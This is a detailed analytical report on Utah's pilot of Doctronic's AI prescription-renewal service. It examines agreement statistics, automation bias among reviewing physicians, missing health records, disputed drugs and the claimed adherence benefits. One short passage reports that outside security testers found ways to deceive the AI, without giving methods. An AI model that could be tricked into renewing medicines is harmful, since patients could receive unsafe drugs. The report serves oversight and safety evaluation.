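If the 72% rate held, the AI recommended roughly 185 renewals a month through September. At that pace, the pilot would take about 16 months to reach 3,000 renewals and more than 13 years to reach 30,000. It could therefore rule out a rate of one serious event per 1,000 renewals before its extended term ends, but not a rate of one per 10,000. If the service later grew to a million renewals a year, one per 10,000 would mean 100 serious events a year.

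These limits are also too optimistic. The rule of three assumes that someone would notice and report every event, and that each renewal is a separate test. Many patients came back for a second or third medicine, so the pilot has tested the AI on fewer people than there were renewals. In Phase 1, a physician could also stop any bad renewal, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the physician's checks as well as the AI's decisions.

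The pilot's patients may also differ from the people who would use an autonomous service. They chose to try a new AI product, so they might be younger and healthier than most people on long-term medicines. They might also have no regular doctor, which could make their renewals riskier. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its memorandum of 6 May that nobody could yet characterize the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because of an "unknown self-selection bias in users."

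### How much agreement would arise by chance

Two reviewers who both approve most requests will often agree even if neither pays attention to the details. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when the reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

To calculate it, the physicians' judgments have to fit into two categories. A physician who wanted more information counts here as not ready to renew, and one who called an escalation overcautious counts as willing to renew. The published percentages then give this table for 100 requests:

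| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| **AI escalated** | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| **Total** | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in 65.5 + 19.3 = 84.8 cases, or about 85%. If their decisions had been unrelated, both would have favored renewal in 0.72 × 0.742 = 53.4% of cases, and neither would have in 0.28 × 0.258 = 7.2%. That makes 60.6% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

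κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of about 0.61 means that the AI's agreement with physicians was about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb puts this at the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, though the labels are arbitrary. If the second physician's approvals also count as agreement, kappa rises to about 0.71.

The table also shows why the overall agreement rate is a poor measure of safety. A program that recommended renewal for every patient would have agreed with the physician in about 74% of cases, but it would have missed every patient who needed a closer look.

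Doctronic's AI did much better than that, but it still missed some cases. The first physician saw a reason not to renew yet in 25.8 of every 100 requests, and the AI recommended renewal in 6.5 of those, or one in four. After the second opinions, the share falls to about one in ten. That figure favors the AI, because the second physician reconsidered the doubtful renewals but apparently not the escalations the first physician had agreed with. Many of the missed cases may have been minor, such as a slightly overdue blood test. Still, a miss rate of 10–25% is more relevant to autonomous renewal than an agreement rate of 91%, because in Phase 2 nobody would catch these cases before the patient got the medicine.

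The state hasn't published an agreement rate that Doctronic must reach, but it has for Legion, whose AI renews a narrower list of psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the 98% covers all requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250. Doctronic's published rates would produce about 38 disagreements in 250 requests, or about 16 if we count only the renewals that the first physician questioned. Second opinions would reduce the 16 to five or six.

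The state may count agreement differently for the two companies, and Doctronic's formulary is much broader. But on these figures Doctronic would miss the target by any of the three counts. Even a system that reached the target, with four disagreements in 250 requests, could have a true disagreement rate of about 4%.

### Reviewers who worked for Doctronic

Fierce Healthcare reported that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They could see what the AI had recommended, and they were paid by a company that needs good results to move to Phase 2. Nothing published suggests that they approved renewals improperly. They questioned 9% of the recommendations, and they had a reason to be careful because every renewal goes out under a physician's name and license.

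Seeing the AI's recommendation first can also bias reviewers who have no stake in the result. The American College of Physicians warned of this "automation bias," in which clinicians put too much trust in a computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Reading an image is a different task from reviewing a renewal, so the size of the effect may differ, but the experiment shows that experienced doctors can follow bad advice even when they have the evidence in front of them.

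The pilot's results give some evidence that physicians didn't simply defer to the AI, since they rejected 31% of its escalations as overcautious. However, they overruled it far more often when it escalated a case than when it recommended renewal. This could be because the AI really was overcautious or because the physicians leaned towards renewing, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

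Doctronic could test for automation bias by asking some physicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. It could also insert cases with known problems and count how many the reviewers catch. Neither the company nor the state has reported running either test.

Some doctors would object to using physicians as the standard. Medical Economics described a *JAMA* essay from 14 August 2026, which argued that autonomous AI may soon provide better care than physicians, and that physicians who oversee it might make the care worse. The article also cites studies in which AI did better than doctors, including one in which a system called AMIE outperformed physicians in simulated exams.

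If the essay is right, some of the 9% may be cases in which Doctronic's AI was correct and the physician asked for an unnecessary test. But that would make the agreement rate a worse measure of safety, because only the patients' later health could show who was wrong when the two disagreed.

### Second opinions and the comparison between physicians

According to the State of Utah slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The state hasn't published the rate of agreement between physicians, but the second opinions behind the 97% figure, with one extra assumption, allow a rough estimate that can be used to check this claim.

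Of every 100 recommendations to renew, the first physician approved 91 and questioned nine, and the second physician then approved about six of those nine. If the two physicians were interchangeable and judged independently, it was a matter of chance who went first, so cases where the first would approve and the second would question should be equally common. A second physician would then have questioned about six of the 91 renewals that the first approved.

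On that assumption, both physicians would approve 85 of the 100 renewals, both would question three, and they would disagree on 12. They would agree 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first physician agreed with the AI, so the Office's statement is plausible.

The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. By the same estimate, the figure would have been about 85% if the state had counted only renewals that both physicians approved.

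The assumption may well be wrong. If the second physician knew that a colleague had already asked for more information, the two judgments were not independent. The company may also have given the disputed cases to a more senior doctor. A proper comparison would need two physicians to separately review the same random sample, including cases nobody had questioned.

Even a good result from that comparison wouldn't show that the AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as a physician. Two doctors might disagree because one wants a potassium test every six months and the other thinks once a year is enough. An AI could disagree with doctors just as often but occasionally make an error that almost no doctor would, such as renewing a drug for someone who had just described an allergic reaction to it.

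### No comparison group and no patient outcomes

The pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed their medicines in the ordinary way, so it is hard to judge whether 9% is a lot. The AI would look better than normal practice if Doctronic's reviewers wanted more information in 15 of 100 renewals from a busy clinic, and worse if they wanted it in only two.

If clinicians often approve renewals with little individual review, as the Office has argued, Doctronic's AI could be an improvement on normal practice because it asks every patient about side effects and new medicines. But the state hasn't measured how the two compare.

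The May figures also count physicians' opinions about renewals, not what happened to the patients afterwards. They don't include hospital visits, dangerous blood pressure readings or bleeding, and nobody has described a system for following up every patient. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its web page that it needed more time to draw firm conclusions about the pilot's performance.

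By the time such data arrive, the AI may have changed. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the results help the company see how to update the system. After an update, the May percentages apply only to the earlier version, and the new one might catch problems better or just approve more readily. TechTarget reported that Mello, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, warned that makers may be able to change an AI system significantly after it is in use, with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

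### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

Before the pilot, the case for Doctronic's safety also depended on agreement with clinicians. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with human clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors, including both of Doctronic's founders, belonged to the company's research group.

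Each patient first described the problem to the AI, which wrote a clinical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 cases (81%), and at least one of its top four matched in 477 (95.4%). The treatment plans were compatible in 496 cases (99.2%).

But the clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient, and they were free to use it. A clinician who has just read that a patient probably has sinusitis may be more likely to diagnose sinusitis. The study therefore had the same weakness as the pilot, and the matches can't show how often the clinicians would have reached the same conclusions on their own.

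An OpenAI language model decided whether the notes matched. Its test for treatment was lenient, since it judged only whether the two plans were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences. The same model also scored the similarity of the two notes from 0 to 10, and the average was only 6.1. One case of urinary tract infection scored 3. The AI listed a broad range of possible diagnoses without linking them to the key symptoms, while the clinician gave a single diagnosis and a more definite plan.

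A physician then reviewed 97 cases in which the model had found no match between the leading diagnoses, although the 81% figure implies 95. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 the physician couldn't decide. These results favor the AI, but its style was so consistent that the physician could tell which notes it had written. Hayat and colleagues acknowledged that this made blinding impractical.

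They also reported that the AI never introduced a potentially harmful error in the cases the physician reviewed. The physician didn't review the roughly 400 cases in which the diagnoses matched. If the clinician had copied a mistake from the AI, the case would have counted as a match and no physician would have reviewed it.

A bigger problem for renewals is that the study tested diagnosis. The patients had a median age of 39, and their most common conditions were acute sinusitis, influenza and acute bronchitis. Just over half had two or more chronic conditions, but Hayat and colleagues did not report whether the AI could identify which of their long-term medicines to continue.

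Their paper also describes a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, that used an AI made by K Health. The AI and the clinicians made the same recommendations in only 56.8% of visits, yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%. Since an AI can often disagree with clinicians and still be rated higher, Doctronic's high agreement rate doesn't prove that its AI is good.

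### Attempts to trick the system

The agreement rate comes from ordinary requests, so it is little evidence of how the AI handles people who deliberately try to deceive it, and outside security testers found weaknesses there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards limit the risk to typical users. That is reasonable for typical users, since most patients have no reason to trick a service that renews their blood-pressure tablets. Leaving controlled substances off the formulary also removes much of the motive. But the Office has not said whether Doctronic fixed the weaknesses or whether the testers tried again afterwards. Fixing and retesting would matter more in Phase 2, when a physician would see a suspicious request only after the renewal had gone to the pharmacy.

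### The independent evaluation

The independent evaluation that the Office has started might address some of these concerns. In its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the Office also listed "third-party validation of reported data" as an improvement to the pilot. Neither the Office nor an evaluator appears to have published any findings, and the Office hasn't publicly named the evaluator or described the method.

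The method will determine how much the evaluation can show. Validating the reported data could mean checking Doctronic's monthly reports against its logs. That would show whether the company had counted correctly, and the 91% might not change. It would not show whether outside physicians would have approved the same renewals if they had decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. To find that out, the evaluator would have to send them a sample of cases, including some that Doctronic's reviewers had approved without hesitation.

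The American College of Physicians urged the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewal until there is clear, independently validated evidence that it is safe and effective. The Office hasn't said whether it will wait for the evaluation before approving such a move.

The state may already have some findings on file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it must give the legislature a public report before 30 November each year on its findings and the agreements in force. Anyone can also use Utah's public records law to request material the Office hasn't published, which could include the number of cases behind the May percentages.

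## Can a renewal be judged without full medical records and laboratory results?

It depends on the medicine. A clinician can reasonably renew an allergy tablet after asking how the patient is doing and checking what pharmacies have dispensed. For metformin and many blood-pressure drugs, the decision also depends on a recent blood test, and Doctronic may not have the result. Its contract requires the company to check Surescripts and interview the patient, but not to obtain the patient's electronic health record (EHR), which contains a clinic's or hospital's notes, diagnoses and test results.

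The physicians who review the AI's recommendations start from the same information. A reviewer can ask for more, but may have no reason to if the patient's answers sound normal.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

A dispensing record lists medicines, doses, quantities and dates. It often covers several pharmacies and prescribers, so it may include a drug the patient's clinic doesn't know about. That makes the system's interaction check more useful for people with several chronic conditions. A long gap between fills can also suggest that someone has stopped taking a medicine.

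An electronic health record (EHR) can show why a patient stopped taking a medicine and whether it is still appropriate. It may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and hospital discharge summaries. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) called the EHR "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record."

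Suppose Frank, who is 67, takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day for diabetes. Surescripts shows that he has collected the same tablets on time for four years. His EHR shows that his eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, has fallen from 68 to 47 to 28 over two years. At an eGFR of 28, metformin can build up in his body and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal excess of acid in the blood. Under the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), patients should stop metformin when their eGFR falls below 30.

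Frank feels well, and when the AI asks about his blood tests, he truthfully says he had them last month. If he doesn't know the result, his answers won't suggest a problem. Surescripts would help if his doctor had prescribed a lower dose, because the newer prescription would trigger an escalation. But if the doctor had told Frank to stop taking the drug, there might be no new prescription to find.

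Leah takes the antidepressant sertraline, which her family doctor prescribed for depression. Last month a psychiatrist diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. An antidepressant taken without a mood stabilizer can trigger mania in some people with this condition, so somebody needs to reconsider the sertraline. If Leah has collected a first supply of lithium, a mood stabilizer, Surescripts will probably show it and the AI could ask why she takes it. If she hasn't, her dispensing record will look the same as before the diagnosis.

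The AI also asks about new medical events, but Leah might not want to tell a chatbot about the diagnosis. If she is becoming manic, she may feel unusually good and say the sertraline is working well, which would count in favor of renewing it.

An EHR wouldn't always solve these problems. The family doctor's file might not include the psychiatrist's notes, and if Frank hadn't had a kidney test for two years, no file would contain his current eGFR, though the EHR would at least show that the test was overdue. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that wants the state to suspend the pilot, listed overdue laboratory work among the things a clinician may have to consider at a renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) said that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

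Such a problem could go unnoticed for longer if patients rarely see a clinician. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. However, a video visit would reveal Frank's kidney problem only if the physician obtained his laboratory results or ordered a new test.

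The pilot could also leave gaps in other doctors' records. The state exempted the AI from the telehealth rule requiring providers to create medical records and make them available to patients, according to the contract posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic still has to log the AI's decisions, but Frank's regular doctor might see only that a pharmacy dispensed more metformin.

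### How the Office compared the pilot with ordinary practice

The Office defends the pilot mainly by arguing that many prescribers don't have full records either. By 2021, about 96% of acute care hospitals outside the federal system and 78% of office-based physicians had used certified electronic health record systems, according to its memorandum, but those systems often fail to share information. The Office compared Doctronic with four kinds of ordinary practice in which the person responsible may lack some of the patient's history but can rely on something else.

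| Setting | What may be missing | What can help make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Long-term records | A physical examination, current vital signs and often a short course of treatment |
| Telehealth service | Records from earlier providers | A conversation with a clinician |
| Clinic renewal queue | A careful look at recent results | A chart that the clinician can open |
| Pharmacist's emergency refill | Diagnoses and laboratory results | A face-to-face conversation and a short supply |

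The Office acknowledged most of these differences. It wrote that the comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model," because an examination or a pharmacist's memory of a customer can partly compensate for missing records. It also conceded that records matter most in chronic disease care, which is what Doctronic's pilot is for. Whether a dose is still right depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit. According to the memorandum, neither a single Surescripts check nor a single conversation with an AI reliably detects these changes.

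The pharmacist's emergency refill is an especially weak comparison. Arizona and Oklahoma allow it only in declared emergencies, and in Utah it gives patients enough medication to last until someone can make a proper decision about the prescription. Doctronic's AI makes that decision itself and can renew a prescription for up to 90 days at a time.

The clinic queue is closer to what Doctronic does. A tired clinician who approves 40 requests without opening a chart may have less information about each patient than the AI has after its interview. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received anecdotal reports that Doctronic sometimes collects a more thorough medical history. But the clinician could open Frank's chart and see his eGFR of 28, while Doctronic's physician may not have a chart to check.

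### The three options

In the memorandum, the Office considered three ways to deal with the missing records:

- **Option A** would require either an EHR or a visit. Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's EHR through a recognized exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second use of the service. Doctronic would then start its own EHR for that patient.
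- **Option B** would encourage the same steps without requiring them. Doctronic would recommend record sharing or a free appointment on the first or second use. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but the company would record their reasons, such as privacy or having no previous doctor.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommended option B. It argued that option A would add little safety because the formulary already leaves out the riskiest drugs and physicians review every renewal in Phase 1. It also said the information available under option B is comparable to what is available in several ordinary settings. It expected the pilot to produce useful data, including on why patients don't share their records.

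The Office was also worried about access. It cited estimates that between 9.7% and about 25% of American adults have no primary care provider, including 22.1% in Utah. These people may have no EHR to retrieve, and some of them could benefit most from an easier way to renew.

But under option A, they could have the free telehealth appointment instead. It would exclude only people who had no retrievable EHR and were unwilling or unable to attend an appointment. That group could still matter, since a patient without a good internet connection might find a video visit difficult, but it is probably much smaller than 22% of adults. Option A might be a bigger problem for Doctronic, which would have to provide the appointments, and for patients who wanted a renewal within minutes.

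Option A also has a weakness that the Office didn't discuss. A patient could satisfy it without providing any laboratory results, because a new EHR based on one video call would contain only what came up in the call. Frank could attend the call, feel fine and have his metformin renewed. A recent eGFR result would be more useful for him than either an appointment or a long medical record without one.

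This suggests a narrower rule than any of the three options. The state could require a recent lab result only for the medicines that need one, which would exempt the allergy tablets. Patients might be able to get the result from their clinic's website and submit it, even if the clinic's system couldn't exchange data with Doctronic's.

### Does the formulary leave out drugs that need blood tests?

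The case for option B depends heavily on the formulary. In the memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote, citing the contract, that the formulary "explicitly excludes" drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The office concluded that the medicines for which a full electronic health record would matter most were already excluded.

Neither the contract's schedules nor Doctronic's public list of excluded categories excludes drugs that need laboratory tests. Schedule B requires the AI to ask whether patients have completed the appropriate tests, which would be unnecessary if none of the drugs needed any.

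The formulary includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, metformin for diabetes, and furosemide, a diuretic that removes excess fluid. Under their FDA-approved labels, patients on all three should have blood tests:

| Medicine | What to test | How often | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | TSH, a hormone that shows whether the dose is right | Every 6–12 months on a stable dose | Too much can disturb the heart rhythm and thin the bones |
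| Metformin | eGFR | At least once a year, and more often in people at risk of kidney problems | The drug can build up if the kidneys fail |
| Furosemide | Potassium and other electrolytes, and kidney function | Frequently in the first few months, then periodically | Low potassium can cause dangerous heart rhythms |

Of the 42 heart and blood-pressure drugs in Schedule C, 19 are either diuretics, drugs that act on the same hormone system as lisinopril, or combinations that include one of these. Doctors ordinarily check kidney function and electrolytes in patients who take these drugs.

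The Office may have meant only drugs that need close monitoring. The formulary excludes warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on frequent blood tests, as well as lithium and methotrexate. On that reading the claim is partly true, and leaving those drugs out does make the pilot safer. But the Office used the claim to argue that an EHR would add little for the remaining medicines. Elsewhere in the memorandum, it gave metformin as an example of a drug for which a kidney test in the EHR is relevant.

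Yearly testing also doesn't mean every renewal needs a new test. If Frank's eGFR had been 85 in March, a clinician could comfortably renew his metformin in June. The AI needs the date and result of the last test, but Schedule B refers only to whether the patient has completed it.

### Physician review and written protocols

The Office's argument relies on physician review, so it will become weaker as the pilot advances. In Phase 1, a physician might notice that Frank is 67 and ask for his kidney results before approving the metformin. In Phase 2, Frank could already have the tablets before anyone asked for those results. Yet the Office didn't limit its recommendation to Phase 1 or commit to reconsidering it when that phase ends.

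The comparison with ordinary practice is also limited because the Office compared the information prescribers have but gave no error rates for clinics, telehealth services or pharmacists. It wrote that clinic queues contribute to mistakes in patients' medication lists and that emergency departments' reliance on Surescripts or patients' memories is associated with prescription discrepancies, so being as well informed as prescribers in these two comparison settings is a low standard.

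Many clinics already have a better alternative to the queue, which is to let nurses or pharmacists renew medicines under a written, physician-approved protocol. For levothyroxine, a protocol might allow a nurse to renew for a year if the chart shows a visit and a normal TSH result from the past 12 months. If the test is overdue, the nurse might order it and renew for only 30 days, so the patient doesn't run out while waiting.

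There is good evidence that people other than doctors can prescribe well. In a 2016 Cochrane review of 46 studies, Weeks and colleagues found that patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol were about as well controlled when nurses or pharmacists prescribed as when doctors did. But those nurses and pharmacists were managing patients' treatment, generally with training and support, so the review is only indirect evidence about protocols for routine renewals.

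An AI could probably follow a written protocol as consistently as a nurse. But a nurse can read the patient's thyroid (TSH) test result in the chart, while Doctronic's AI may have to rely on the patient's statement that the test was done. Renewals are simple enough to delegate under a protocol largely because someone has already collected the facts the protocol depends on.

To measure how much the missing facts matter, the pilot could have reviewing physicians judge a sample of renewals on the AI's information alone, then decide again after looking at each patient's EHR. The Office's preference for option B would look reasonable if they changed their minds in one case out of 200, but would be hard to defend if they did so in one out of ten. Option B would collect patients' reasons for not sharing their records, but those reasons can't be used to work out how often the records would change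 a physician's decision.

### The disputed drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly objected to several medicines on the formulary. In the same memorandum, the Office proposed special rules for these medicines after consulting clinical experts. The rules for some of them go well beyond option B, because patients would need a blood test or a physician visit to keep getting renewals.

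| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Bleeding questions before every renewal, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit around day 90, physician review twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file |
| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No autonomous renewal |
| Long-term prednisone | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
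| Chlorthalidone | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and the danger is greatest in people with damaged hearts. A patient who has had a heart attack since the last prescription may no longer be able to take it safely. Checking for heart damage can require an electrocardiogram or a scan, which a chatbot can't perform. The Office also wanted to exclude other drugs of this type, but flecainide was the only one Doctronic listed for heart rhythm problems.

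Apixaban and rivaroxaban make blood clot less easily, and clopidogrel stops platelets from sticking together. All three can cause serious bleeding. The proposed question about painkillers is useful because patients can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so it often won't appear in Surescripts. The blood tests also matter because the kidneys clear part of each dose of apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a patient with failing kidneys may have too much of the drug in the blood.

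However, refusing to renew a blood thinner can be as dangerous as renewing it. Someone who takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots, could have a stroke after running out. The Office would require current laboratory results for renewal, but it didn't specify what should happen when they are missing. A week's wait for an appointment could leave the patient without protection, but a same-day call with a physician who could authorize a short supply would solve the problem.

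The rules for these three drugs also leave out ticagrelor, which is on the formulary. Ticagrelor prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel and can also cause serious bleeding.

Short steroid courses raise a different concern, because renewing one would start a second course for what might be a new illness. For example, a doctor might prescribe methylprednisolone for six days, with a smaller dose each day, to calm a severe allergic reaction. Long-term prednisone can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. It can also suppress the adrenal glands, which normally make the body's own steroid hormones, so a patient who suddenly stops can become dangerously ill. As with the blood thinners, a missed appointment shouldn't leave the patient without tablets.

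Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can lower potassium enough to disturb the heart rhythm and sodium enough to cause confusion. The proposed blood test would detect both. But the Office's wording of the rule apparently allows the test to be done up to 30 days after the AI's first renewal.

It is also hard to see why chlorthalidone requires a blood test when furosemide, torsemide and hydrochlorothiazide don't. All three are diuretics on the formulary that can also lower potassium. The Office seems to have worked from the drugs board members had complained about instead of checking the whole formulary for similar risks.

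The state has adopted at least some of the proposals. Its slides for the Medical Licensing Board listed "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements," a clarified process for "certain drugs" and the removal of one drug. The slides didn't name the drug, but flecainide is the most likely candidate, since the Office had proposed removing no other drug by name. The Office has probably also adopted some version of option B and new rules for some of the disputed medicines.

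The slides don't include the terms, so it isn't clear whether Doctronic must now have a kidney test on file before it renews apixaban or must only ask more questions. For metformin, the Office didn't propose a blood-test requirement. If Frank declined to share his records and turned down the free appointment, the AI could still recommend another 90 days of tablets without knowing that his eGFR was 28.

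## Has the pilot saved time or money, or kept patients on their medicines?

Nobody has published good evidence that the pilot has saved time or money, or kept patients on their medicines. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its web page that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits," because it had left most outcome measures for later phases, when it would know more about safety. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office still called the benefits "prospective."

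In its January announcement, however, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot "is tracking" how promptly patients got their medicines, how costs and workloads changed, and how closely patients took their medicines as prescribed (adherence). The state may still be able to work out some of this from Surescripts records, which show when each patient last collected tablets and how long any gap lasted.

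In the meantime, the Office had anecdotes from people who said that the service works in several languages and at any hour, and that they learn right away what will happen to a request. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a customer needed a new authorization. These advantages are plausible for someone who has no refills left on a Sunday, but the Office didn't report how many people had sent feedback or how many had complained.

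### Newer figures on use

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, which relayed data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Physicians were still approving every renewal in July, so "completed" presumably means that the AI recommended the renewal and a physician approved it.

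That is at most 26% of requests, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the May results. Both percentages can be right if the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision. The other requests may have come from people who wanted a medicine that isn't on the formulary, failed the identity check or gave up partway. If so, the pilot has produced far fewer renewals than the roughly 1,670 that a 72% rate would imply.

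In the same data, both reviewing physicians questioned the safety of 13 renewals. If these are the 3% that neither physician found appropriate, the company's 97% figure comes from only about 430 renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's numbers for the state.

The quick repeat use that Pavelle described to Fierce Healthcare suggests that patients found the service convenient. The test of adherence is whether they return about three months later, when their 90 days of tablets run out, but neither Doctronic nor the state has published how many did.

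### Where the 125,000 deaths come from

The argument for a health benefit is that some patients miss doses because their prescriptions lapse, faster renewal prevents some of those gaps, and fewer gaps make people healthier. Supporters usually begin with the size of the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum linked poor medication adherence to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Pavelle cites the same number of deaths and the low end of the spending range, $100 billion.

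The memorandum cites a 2014 review article by Iuga and McGuire, who took the dollar range from earlier work. The top of the range is close to a 2009 estimate of $290 billion from the New England Healthcare Institute, a research group. That estimate covered illness from all drug-related problems, including poor prescribing and diagnosis, so missed doses account for only part of it. People were already citing the $100 billion figure in the early 1990s, when the country spent much less on health care than it does now.

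The death figure is older still. It seems to come from the proceedings of a 1984 symposium, where Burrell and Levy estimated how many people died because they didn't take their heart and circulation drugs properly. That was before statins went on sale, and the estimate may be too high or too low for today's patients.

It is also hard to work out how many deaths missed doses cause, because people who take their tablets reliably tend to look after themselves in other ways. Simpson and colleagues pooled 21 studies in the *BMJ* in 2006 and found that patients with good adherence had 44% lower odds of dying than patients with poor adherence. Good adherence was associated with the same 44% reduction among patients taking a placebo, so these comparisons can make missed doses look much deadlier than they are. Trials do show that blood-pressure drugs and statins prevent strokes and heart attacks,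 so long gaps are certainly harmful for some people, but nobody knows the total number of deaths from missed doses.

### How often is a lapsed prescription the reason?

Pavelle has said Doctronic could address about 30% of the problem, but he has described that 30% in two ways. In March, he told Managed Healthcare Executive that "a person's inability to get their prescription renewed" accounts for about 30% of the avoidable spending. In the later Fierce Healthcare interview, he attributed the 30% to "friction in the system," and his examples included patients who can't afford the medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions doesn't lower the price of the drug, so on the broader description it could fix less than 30%, perhaps much less. Neither article gives a source for the number.

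It might come from surveys. In one commissioned in 2013 by the National Community Pharmacists Association, about a third of people who had missed doses gave running out of medicine as a reason, and more said they forgot. But some people run out because they haven't collected refills they still have, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them.

Even if the 30% figure were reliable, it wouldn't mean that lapsed prescriptions cause 30% of the deaths. People who decide that statins are bad for them and stop for good probably account for more of the harm than people who miss a few doses of lisinopril while waiting four days for more.

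The memorandum's comparison of waiting times has a similar problem. The Office compared the minutes that an AI renewal takes with the weeks or months that people in Utah may wait for an appointment with a new doctor. That comparison is fair for patients who have no doctor, but most people with a long-term prescription can ask the clinic that wrote it for a renewal, which may take a day or several days. A pharmacist's emergency supply can also cover some gaps. To measure what the pilot adds, the state would need to know what the pilot's users would have done without it.

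### What happens when medicines become easier to get

Researchers have tested other ways of making long-term medicines easier to obtain and found mostly modest gains. They often measure adherence as the proportion of days covered, the share of days on which a patient had tablets available. If Ruth runs out of lisinopril for one week in a year, her proportion is 358/365, or 98%, so closing that gap would add two percentage points.

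Some pharmacies synchronize refills so that patients can collect all their medicines in one trip. Krumme and colleagues (2018) compared Medicare patients in these programs with a matched group outside them, nearly 23,000 people in all. Patients in the programs had tablets for 87% of days, compared with 84% for the others. Program patients also had 9% fewer hospitalizations and emergency visits, but about the same rate of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The study wasn't randomized, so the patients who joined may have been more organized to begin with.

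Patients also appear to adhere better when they get longer supplies. Taitel and colleagues (2012), who worked for the pharmacy chain Walgreens, studied about 53,000 Medicaid patients in California and found adherence roughly 20% higher with 90-day refills than with 30-day ones. Part of that difference comes from how adherence is measured, because a patient who collects 90 days of tablets counts as covered for 90 days whether or not she takes them. A 2018 review by King and colleagues also linked longer prescriptions to better adherence, but found too little evidence to tell whether patients' health improved.

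Better evidence comes from a randomized trial that addressed a different barrier, cost. In 2011 Choudhry and colleagues reported on 5,855 people who had recently had a heart attack, about half of whom got their heart drugs free. Adherence was only four to six percentage points higher in that group. The rate of the main outcome, a first major vascular event or a procedure to reopen an artery, was 7% lower, which could have been chance. Some secondary outcomes improved. Since free medicine had such modest effects even in people who had recently had a heart attack, faster renewals will probably have a smaller average effect, though they could matter a great deal to the few patients who would otherwise go weeks without a drug.

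The pilot is too small to detect an effect of this size. Suppose it raised the proportion of days covered by three points, as the synchronization programs did, and that the proportion varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is about

n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 700

Doctronic had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, for even fewer people, and the pilot had no comparison group.

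The pilot's 90-day limit also works against the lesson about longer supplies. Ruth's doctor could prescribe 90 tablets with three refills, enough for about a year. Doctronic's AI can authorize at most 90 days, so Ruth would have to come back four times and repeat the identity check and interview each time. There are good safety reasons for the limit, but she could run out of tablets each time she needs a renewal.

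### The price to the patient

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in January 2026, Medical Economics reported. By July, the company's page for patients described the service as "currently free in Utah." Nonalgorithmic gave the price as $4 in November, so either Doctronic had started charging again or that figure was out of date. The medicine costs extra.

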